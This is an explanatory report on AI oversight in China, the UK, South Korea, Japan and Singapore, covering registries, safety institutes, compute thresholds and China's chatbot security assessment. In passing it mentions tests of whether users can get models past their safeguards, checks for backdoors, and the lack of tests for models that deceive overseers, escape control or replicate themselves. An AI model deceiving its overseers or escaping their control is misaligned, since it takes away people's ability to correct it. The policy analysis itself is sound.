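# AI oversight in China, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Singapore through algorithm registration, safety institutes and voluntary frameworks

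## Registration, testing and voluntary guidance as tools of AI oversight

AI oversight is what a government does to find out what artificial intelligence systems can do and to limit the harm they cause. China, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Singapore mostly do this through some mix of three tools: requiring companies to register their systems with the state, testing AI models at a public institute, and publishing voluntary guidance. A model is the trained software at the core of an AI product, such as the language model behind a chatbot.

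The five countries oversee AI differently from the European Union and the United States. The EU has one broad law, the AI Act, which already applies in part and takes full effect in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The US has no general AI statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found none, and the main federal attempts since then to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, as listed in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

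China, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Singapore are grouped here because of the tools they chose to oversee AI, regardless of their size. China may look out of place beside Singapore because it is a leading AI developer. Chinese models dominate the ranking of open models (those whose files anyone can download) in *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

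### Filing, testing and guidance

China's algorithm registry, a state database, is the clearest example of a duty to file. Since 2022, companies have had to register any recommendation algorithm (the software that picks which posts, videos or products a user sees) that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. One early entry covers the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. The public part describes a score that adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, pointed out that an outsider could have guessed this. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that runs the registry, receives more than the public sees. According to the registry's user manual, companies have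 to submit the name and source of each training data set and a security self-assessment, though they do not seem to have to submit the code.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is an example of oversight through testing. Its staff get access to models, ideally before developers release them, and each test provides evidence about one model at one time. The institute's early tests examined whether models could help someone mount a cyberattack, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether they could carry out a chain of actions without human guidance, and whether users could persuade them to bypass their safeguards.

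Companies have no legal duty to follow voluntary guidance. Around the time it founded its AI safety institute, the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a guide to good practice for developers that explains, among other things, what independent testing can contribute. Singapore relies on documents of this kind for most of its AI governance.

### Regulators and research bodies

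Depending on its powers, a regulator can demand documents, require changes, impose fines or take a product off the market. A research body can only make requests, run tests and publish its findings.

Most safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study advanced AI, are research bodies rather than regulators. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that they were technical government institutions with a remit covering the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and does not aim to certify any system as safe. It is also not responsible for release decisions, so developers still decide how to respond when a test finds something alarming.

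Araujo and colleagues argue that leaving government testing institutes without powers kept them small, expert and out of political fights. They also think that being part of the state gave the institutes some leverage, since a company that refuses voluntary access may later be compelled to grant it. Critics have worried that institutes that depend on close relations with companies may go easy on them.

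The prospect of a future British law gives UK AISI limited leverage over American developers, and little when their own government asks them to withhold models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that UK AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model. They add that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had done their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

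A state can assign AI testing and regulation to the same body or to separate ones. The EU's AI Office does both. South Korea's AI law provides a legal basis for a safety institute but leaves enforcement to a ministry.

### Binding law and guidance

Companies must obey laws and may ignore guidance, but a binding law can still carry light penalties or none. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and South Korea's caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,300), which the ministry can impose only on a company that has ignored a corrective order, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

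Guidance becomes harder to ignore when a law refers to it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain official technical standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The standards are optional, but a company that doesn't follow them has to prove its compliance from scratch. A procedure can also be stricter than its name suggests. China's filing is formally a notification, yet MERICS calls the review of public chatbots "a de-facto licensing regime". What happens to a company that refuses to comply is therefore a better guide to a scheme's force than its label.

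### Rules on services, on uses and on models

Suppose a company trains a large language model, offers it to the public as a chatbot, and sells it to employers as a tool for sorting job applications. Three kinds of rule could apply.

A rule on services applies according to what a company offers to the public. China's registry is one such rule, and it requires companies to file if their service can influence opinion. A company must therefore file for a small algorithm in a popular app, but not for a much larger one used inside a factory.

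A rule on uses applies according to the decision the system feeds into. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. South Korea has a similar category, "high-impact AI". In the example, such a rule would cover the recruitment tool but not the chatbot, although both use the same model.

A rule on models applies to the developer because of the model's own characteristics, before anyone has decided how to use it. The reasoning is that a very capable general-purpose model might help with a cyberattack whatever its owner markets it for. Other rules still have to cover a good deal. Heim and Koessler (2024), who argue for model rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say that unfair hiring decisions arise largely from how people apply AI, and that most requirements in a full legal framework should not depend on a model's size.

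### Frontier models and training compute

Rules for AI models mostly target frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments including China's signed at a British summit in November 2023, refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This description is reasonable but hard to use as a legal test, because the standard changes with every new release. A company planning a training run for next spring cannot tell whether the law will apply. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is still no single agreed definition. Governments have tended instead to use the amount of computing that went into training.

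Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part. The total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which is a number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second. Running for a week, or 604,800 seconds, it gets through

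312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 51* page, and its developer takes on extra duties. Reaching that threshold takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly a thousand A100 chips running at full capacity for a year. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists further conditions, such as the use of state-of-the-art technology.

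The number of operations used to train a model is a strange measure of its danger, and the case for using it as a threshold rests more on timing than on accuracy. Developers have to budget for a training run, so they know approximately how many operations it will use before it starts. Capability tests would measure danger more directly, but they need a finished model. The cloud companies that rent out chips can check the number of operations without seeing anyone's code or data. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. The threshold also spares small firms, because large runs are expensive. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the final training run would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff. The European Commission puts the cost of training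 with 10²⁵ operations in the tens of millions.

Compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to make it more capable, which tends to make it riskier, but none of these relationships is exact. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the compute threshold only as an "initial filter". They argue that developers who cross it should have to notify the authorities and test the model, and that the safeguards required should depend on the test results. EU law similarly places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

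Some objections to compute thresholds have grown stronger since 2024. The legal thresholds are fixed, while the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also criticizes regulators' dependence on numbers the companies report themselves. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, and the Korean threshold is only ten times the European one. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, which is an argument for lowering the thresholds rather than raising them.

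*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU threshold and the American one, which has since been revoked, leave out the computing a model does after training, when it answers questions. In its hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at length or tries many answers. That smaller training run would fall below both the EU and South Korean thresholds. Current models do use these methods, and this looks like the most serious of the objections to compute thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute spent on a model's main training run as its example of a proxy that can go wrong, but grants that imperfect proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Those advantages are probably enough to keep compute thresholds in law as a trigger for closer scrutiny,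 though compute was never much good for finer distinctions.

### From the Chinese registry to the Korean law

China created its algorithm registry a few months before ChatGPT's release and designed it with news feeds and shopping apps in mind. Governments set up the safety institutes in quick succession after the Bletchley summit.

- March 2022: China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect. In August the CAC publishes the first thirty registry entries.
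- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches its institute on the closing day, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records.
- 2024: Japan sets up an institute in February. Singapore gives the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, in May, and South Korea opens its institute in November.
- May 2025: Japan's parliament passes its AI law.
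- 22 January 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act comes into force.

### Five questions for comparing the schemes

Five questions make it possible to compare the schemes, although a Chinese filing number and a British test report seem to have little in common.

1. Who is covered? The answer may turn on the audience a service reaches, the decisions it affects, or the compute behind the model. Some schemes cover only the companies that volunteer.
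2. At what moment? A duty can bite before training, before release, or only once something has gone wrong.
3. What must the company show? This ranges from a short written description to access to the model itself, and a description is worth only as much as the regulator's ability to check it.
4. Who can stop a release? A safety institute may find a serious danger and have no means of keeping the product off the market.
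5. What is the penalty? A fine that would ruin a start-up can be a rounding error for a company able to pay for a frontier training run. Losing permission to operate is another matter.

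## China's registry of recommendation and synthetic-media algorithms

The algorithm registry rests on a set of Chinese rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Four agencies issued them: the CAC, which coordinates enforcement, the ministries for industry and public security, and the market regulator. Article 2, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), covers five kinds of algorithm used to provide information online:

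- generating or synthesising content
- personalised recommendation, as in a video feed
- ranking and selection, as in a list of trending topics
- search filtering
- dispatch and decision-making, as when a delivery app assigns orders to couriers

### Who has to file

A company that uses one of these algorithms must file only if its service has public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, a phrase that the 2022 rules do not define. Companies rely instead on a 2018 CAC regulation, which covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), as well as any service with such a function attached. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people to take a particular action.

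The registration requirement covers most consumer apps. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, the lawyers Wang and Yang advise companies that any service offering information to the public may meet the test. The filings support this reading. Amap, a navigation app, has registered the algorithm that picks which hotels and restaurants to show. Aliyun Drive, an online storage service, has registered one that scans users' files for pornography, fraud and "feudal superstition".

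Under the rules, a company must file within ten working days after it starts the service. It has ten working days to update its entry after a change, and twenty to cancel the entry after closing the service. The regulator must respond within thirty working days. If the documents are complete, it issues a filing number, which the company must display in its app with a link to the published information.

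### Users' rights and fines

The same rules give users some rights that all providers of recommendation services must respect, including those that need not file. A provider must explain the basic principles of its algorithm and let people switch recommendations off or see results that ignore their personal characteristics. Users can also delete the tags the algorithm has attached to them. In its published notice, Amap explains how to reach the off switch through four levels of menu and tells users who can't find it that they can contact customer service.

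Other articles bar providers from drawing minors into addiction or using a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest.

If a company fails to file, the authorities first issue a warning and set a deadline. If it refuses to comply, or if the case is serious, they can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) and order it to temporarily stop updating the information on its service. They can impose the same penalties on a company that used false documents to obtain its filing number, and can also cancel the filing. The fines are small, so the suspension is the only serious threat to a large platform. The duties towards couriers, minors and shoppers carry no separate fine, because Article 32 leaves their enforcement to other laws.

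### Synthetic media and its suppliers

In January 2023 a second set of rules extended filing to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using techniques such as deep learning to generate or edit media. The definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) includes text, question-and-answer dialogue, cloned voices, music, swapped faces, images, video and virtual scenes. The filing test and procedure stayed the same. Both sets of rules were still in force in April 2026, when the law firm Han Kun published Xie, Ren and Zhou's overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

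The main change was that technical suppliers also have to file. A firm that sells voice-cloning software to a short-video app may need its own filing number in addition to the app's. Article 19 requires only that suppliers follow the providers' procedure by analogy, which leaves some doubt about when the duty applies. Xie and colleagues interpret the duty as covering suppliers that meet the public opinion test.

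The 2023 rules also require providers to verify users' identities, embed a mark in generated content and add a visible label where the content could mislead people. App stores must check whether a deep synthesis service has filed, and remove or refuse services that break the rules, which gives providers a stronger reason to file than the fines do.

In July 2023, for example, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services and referred their developers to the deep synthesis rules (Xie and Zhao, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). The operator cited missing licences, including one from the industry ministry, so the case is better evidence of the power of app stores than of the filing requirement.

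The registry grew quickly from its first thirty entries. Companies had filed 940 deep synthesis algorithms by April 2024, according to Liu (2025) in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* lists 487 more, added in a single batch that August. Public generative AI services now have a separate filing procedure, which 1,245 had completed by the end of October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

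### What a company submits

The registry's instruction manual is the best public source on what regulators receive. Sheehan and Du analysed its screenshots for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The Pekingnology newsletter article *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* goes through the manual field by field. These sources and Guangzhou's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, give a fairly full picture of the procedure.

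1. The company files its own details, such as its registration number, business licence and monthly active users. It can go on to the algorithm only after the regulator has approved this part.
2. It submits a signed undertaking and an account of how it meets its duties on algorithm security. Liu adds that it must name a responsible person, set up a dedicated security body and have a plan for incidents.
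3. It describes the product and its functions, including whether users must register under their real names. Each function gets fewer than 500 Chinese characters.
4. It enters the algorithm's type, name, version and launch date, writes a summary of up to 200 characters and picks the area of use from a menu. It also declares whether the inputs include biometric or identity information. Further fields cover training data, "algorithm strategy" and the prevention of risks.
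5. It uploads a security self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish, each as a file of up to 20 megabytes.

The self-assessment may be the most informative item, but outsiders never see it. Sheehan and Du could not tell how the CAC defines security, so the self-assessment might cover control of public expression, attacks on the model, or both. It might also be anything from cursory to comprehensive.

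Sources also disagree on whether companies must describe their training data. Sheehan and Du took the names and sources of data sets to be required, while Pekingnology read the whole part on training data as optional. If Pekingnology is right, the CAC may know much less about what goes into these models than the Carnegie analysis suggests.

Both analyses date from the registry's first year. On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the old system with a single one for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, as it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The registry's fields may have changed at the same time.

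### What Douyin's public entry reveals

The published part of a filing is usually one page with six short answers. The company writes the answers, and Liu complains that the company also chooses how much to reveal.

Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, filed its personalised recommendation algorithm in the first batch. According to Pekingnology's translation, the algorithm uses information about a person's device, location and behaviour, including clicks, searches, follows, downloads and purchases. It uses this information to select videos from a pool of candidates and estimate how likely the person is to interact with each one. It then applies "sorting, scattering, intervention, and other mechanisms" before showing the videos, and the person's reaction feeds back into the model.

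Douyin also describes a remedy for what Chinese officials call information cocoons, feeds that narrow to what a person already likes. Each batch of recommendations includes some content from categories the user has seldom watched and one randomly chosen item.

An outsider learns from the entry which data Douyin collects, that it predicts interaction, and that it deliberately adds variety. Someone who studies recommender systems would have guessed most of this. The entry gives no weights, so a reader cannot tell whether a comment counts for more than watching a video to the end. It also omits the share of unfamiliar content and any test results. It does not explain the word "intervention", which could cover anything from removing duplicates to promoting state media. The entry is useful to outsiders mainly because it puts a few promises on record under the company's name.

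Douyin later published much more on its own "safety and trust" site, which opened in March 2025 and explains how the algorithm predicts behaviour (TechNode, 2025). Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示* describes an interactive demonstration that followed. The demonstration shows a "two-tower" model, in which one network represents the user as a list of numbers, another does the same for the video, and the model scores how well the two lists match. Visitors can also move a slider to add randomness and see the feed become more varied. This material is still the company's own account, but it is far more useful than the registry entry.

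### Why the CAC wanted a registry

When the CAC issued the 2022 rules, it named discrimination, overcharging of existing customers and addiction as the problems, and said that they threatened "ideological security" as well as fairness and users' rights. The rules reflect all these concerns, but control of information is probably the main motive. Companies have to register an algorithm only if the service using it could sway or mobilise the public, so an algorithm that cheats shoppers is otherwise exempt from registration. The day before the rules took effect, the CAC stressed the need for firmer control of companies that can influence public opinion (TechNode, 2022).

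Article 14 forbids companies from manipulating trending lists or search results to influence public opinion. Article 11, however, requires them to serve the state's purposes by presenting content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in trending lists and in pop-up windows.

Weibo's chief executive said at a CAC event in March 2025 that 96% of the current-affairs topics on Weibo's hot-search list in 2024 had come from media organisations, and that the company was giving extra traffic to "positive energy" topics (covered by Li, Lei and Zhou in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*). The formula in Weibo's registry entry has no obvious term for such a preference.

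Concerns about platform power also shaped the rules. The market regulator joined the rule-making only after the first draft, and the final version added an article against using algorithms for monopolistic ends. It also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". The concerns have some basis, since Douyin and its rival Kuaishou account for almost 70% of the time people spend on short-video apps, according to *Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform* (Guan, Sun and Bao, 2025).

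Delivery couriers had meanwhile become a public issue, because dispatch algorithms contributed to dangerous working conditions, and Article 20 responded to that.

### A map for regulators or unchecked paperwork

Sheehan and Du are cautiously positive about the registry. They argue that officials previously "didn't know what they didn't know", and that a rough list of influential algorithms helps the CAC see the gaps in its knowledge and gives it a basis for further demands. They compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet, which many people thought futile until the state had learned enough about the industry to tighten control. The law allows further demands because Article 28 lets regulators carry out their own assessments and requires companies to provide data and technical support.

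A complete set of documents is enough to get a filing number under Article 25. Liu, a law graduate student, says the review checks form, not substance, and objects that the template is the same regardless of an algorithm's risk.

Liu also finds Chinese lawyers divided over whether a filing is effectively a licence, an official confirmation, a notification or just record-keeping. He prefers record-keeping, partly because he thinks a licence would hold back new technology. But he also recommends strict approval before launch, which is hard to distinguish from a licence.

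The regulator's limited technical expertise is another weakness. Sheehan and Du cite a report that staff of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting. Officials who need such explanations would struggle to spot a misleading self-assessment.

Zhang, Yan and Zhang (2024), in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, recorded what recommendation algorithms showed to users and found that they could measure differences in the results without access to the software. They propose that regulators run such tests on a large scale. This seems more promising than relying on companies' filings, because a test records what an algorithm does rather than what the company has written about it.

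### The algorithm campaign and its results

Regulators have pressed platforms over their algorithms, mostly through campaigns. The largest ran from 12 November 2024 to 14 February 2025 and again involved four agencies. It targeted information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, the treatment of gig workers, price discrimination and poor protection of users such as minors and the elderly, according to the lawyer Cai in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. Platforms had to check themselves against an official list and correct what they found. According to Fortune (2024), shares in the delivery company Meituan fell 3% on the Monday after the announcement, while Hong Kong's technology index fell only 0.3%.

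The campaign changed products. Meituan published how it allocates orders and promised to phase out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025, according to Wang's *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*. That promise probably matters more to couriers than any registry entry. Douyin added a page where users can review what they have watched and adjust their preferences, and the social shopping app Xiaohongshu built a similar tool with an "Explore More" button, as Dou (2025) reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*.

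The CAC was only partly satisfied. In May 2025, one of its officials conceded that some of the new features worked badly and that recommended content was still not as good as the public expected.

Cases in which a filing helped are much harder to find. Dou's account of the results includes no fault that officials discovered through the registry, and most of the faults they pursued were visible to anyone with the app. In September 2025, for example, the CAC took action against Weibo and Kuaishou for letting celebrity gossip and trivia dominate their trending lists, as Li (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment*.

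Compliance with the publication duty also looks patchy. According to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025), the Beijing regulator ordered large platforms in August 2025 to publish the principles, aims and workings of their recommendation algorithms. Article 16 had required this since March 2022.

Enforcement against synthetic media has likewise concentrated on what people post. By early September 2026, a campaign against AI misuse, including the impersonation of real people, had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). In October 2026, the labour ministry proposed dedicated rules for gig work in a 54-article draft, covered by Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig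 Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*. The proposal strongly suggests that Article 20 had not settled the matter.

The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, still named information cocoons, addiction and algorithmic bias as problems in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), an article published on 1 December. The CAC had cited similar problems as reasons for the rules. Their persistence does not prove that the registry failed, since nobody knows how platforms would have behaved without it. Zhuang intends to keep algorithm filing and combine it with assessment, monitoring and enforcement.

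## China's filing requirement for public generative AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and describe its algorithm. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other central regulators issued on 10 July 2023 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The Measures took effect that August.

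The regulators wanted to limit the risks of public-facing services without holding back the industry. Zou and Zhang emphasise the first aim in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", while Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation.

### Who has to file, and who is exempt

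The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; translation in AGORA) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Offering a model through an API, which lets other companies' software use it, also counts as providing a service.

Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. Han Kun (2023) summarised this as an exclusion for research and internal applications. Without filing, a bank can give its staff a chatbot and a laboratory can train a model of any size. In *China's AI Landscape*, a study of the filing records written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian points out that military research and overseas operations also fall outside the system.

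Article 17 requires filing only for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, the same test as for recommendation algorithms. A general-purpose chatbot will discuss nearly any topic with anyone, so it almost certainly meets the test. Qian goes further and describes filing as compulsory for all public-facing models.

The rules apply to foreign companies even if they run their services from abroad. If such a service breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

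### Why one chatbot may need two filings

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. It does not mention a separate filing for generative AI, but the CAC runs one. China therefore has two lists for generative technology, an older one for deep synthesis algorithms and a newer one for generative AI services. The difference between them is complicated and they overlap somewhat, according to *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study of both lists as of April 2025 by the consultancy Trivium China.

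Roughly speaking, an algorithm filing describes one function, while a generative AI filing covers a model or a whole service. DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, has an algorithm filing for a tool that turns video call audio into meeting minutes. Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics subsidiary, has a generative AI filing for its large model.

A company that trains its own model and opens it to the public as a chatbot is both providing a generative AI service and running an algorithm that synthesises dialogue, so it may need two filing numbers. The CAC's new online system accepts both kinds of filing, but the legal duties remain separate.

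### From the provincial office to the published list

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained a language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot.

1. The start-up finishes the model, because regulators do not review unfinished ones.
2. It assesses the model against a national standard and writes a report. It also prepares its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
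3. It submits everything to the cyberspace office of Zhejiang province, which reviews the documents and passes the case to the central CAC.
4. The CAC completes the filing and issues a number. Cainiao's number is ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116, which combines the province, the model's name in romanised Chinese and a date.
5. The CAC adds the chatbot to its public list, which it now updates about every two months. The start-up must show the model's name and number prominently in the product, as the CAC repeated in its notice of 20 November 2026.

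Qian found that the review of a new model takes two to five months. Officials in Beijing have cut the average to two months by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

A second company that builds a homework helper on this chatbot's model only has to register the app with the provincial office, because the model already has a filing. The provincial office handles the registration without the central CAC. Qian estimates that this still takes two to three months.

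Registration, the lighter route, is for companies that use a model as it is, so the company may not qualify if it changes the model. Qian classes fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) as model development, alongside training from scratch.

### The security assessment

The assessment follows GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. Its 2024 predecessor, TC260-003 (translated in AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*), already called for providers to submit an assessment report when they file.

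The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its stated purpose is to support filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would struggle to complete either. Several companies that have to meet the standard helped to draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a full translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the drafters.

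The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, the company must write a minimum number of test questions.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
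| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, physical and mental health | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870.

The assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", mainly meaning that it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not use the source. The company checks again after collection, then filters all the data.

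Reviewers then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

To test the finished model, the company needs two more question banks, one with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and one with at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, presumably so that a model can't pass the test by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. The company must update all three banks every month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week.

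### One test worked through

For the main test, evaluators draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000 and read the model's answers. Suppose they find a listed risk in 87 of 1,000 answers. The pass rate is then

(1,000 − 87) ÷ 1,000 = 91.3%.

The model passes because it could have given 13 more bad answers and still met the 90% minimum. It must also achieve a pass rate of at least 90% when software checks its answers to at least 1,000 questions.

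The evaluators next draw 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% (285) of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% (15) of those it should answer. If it refuses only 280 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 93.3%, it fails the output assessment even with a perfect score on the main test.

The 90% is an average across all 31 risks, and the standard sets no minimum for each one. A company may write as few as 20 questions about privacy, and a random half of a 2,000-question bank would include about ten of them. A model could answer every question badly on ten risks with this few questions and still score 90%. The refusal test might not detect this either, because it only has to cover the political and discrimination groups.

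Another weakness is that companies can write the questions, run the tests and judge the answers themselves, though regulators and outside evaluators can also use the standard to repeat the tests. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because competition in Chinese AI is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

### Political content, privacy and dangerous capabilities

The first two groups in the assessment, political content and discrimination, account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard allocates, or about 75%. The first group includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography, which many other countries would want a chatbot to avoid too.

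The rules on data address privacy more than the test questions do. Companies need people's consent, or another legal basis, to train on their personal information, and evaluators check at least 4,000 training items for such information. Companies must also let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, through a switch that takes no more than four clicks to reach.

The standard has little on dangerous capabilities. None of its 31 risks concerns a model's ability to escape human control, or to help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. An answer containing instructions for a weapon could still fail under the risks covering terrorism or harm to health. Companies have to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, and monitor attacks on the model. But they don't have to measure how much a model could help an attacker,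 or whether it would deceive the people overseeing it.

TC260-003 advised providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans or replicate itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks. The 2025 standard drops this advice, although models have since become far more capable.

### How many services have filed

Companies completed 446 generative AI filings and 330 registrations in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The later totals below come from CAC notices. The February totals are as reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), the June totals in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the August totals in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*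 (2026). The October figures come directly from the CAC.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

There were 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Registrations have recently grown faster than filings, with 224 registrations and 133 filings in September and October. More companies now seem to be building on models that others have filed.

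The latest filings include three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction. In July 2026, China introduced separate rules for services that imitate human interaction.

### What researchers learned from the lists

In April 2025, Trivium China counted 3,739 generative tools across both lists: 3,234 deep synthesis algorithms and 505 generative AI services. It estimated that they came from about 2,000 companies. State-affiliated organisations held about 22% of the entries and foreign companies held 0.5%.

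A company's number of entries is a poor measure of its technical strength. Alibaba had 66, while DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just surprised observers worldwide, had only three. Filers described another 971 entries as "large models", but Trivium China suspects that most were lightly modified copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

Qian examined more than 6,000 records dating up to November 2025 and also found that private companies led. State bodies mostly built specialised tools, such as customer service assistants for banks. Five provinces and cities accounted for over 80% of the models developed and deployed.

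Subsidies may explain part of this concentration. Dozens of cities in those five places pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000) for each filing. Some companies may therefore file for the money, and Qian warns against using the totals to measure innovation.

The lists rarely show updates to a model, which is the most important finding for oversight. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, although R1 added extended step-by-step reasoning. The national standard tells companies to have a procedure for reassessing a model after an important update, but outsiders cannot tell from the lists whether they did so. Because the lists record model families, they are more useful for finding out who operates in the market than for learning what those companies' current models can do.

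### Penalties and enforcement

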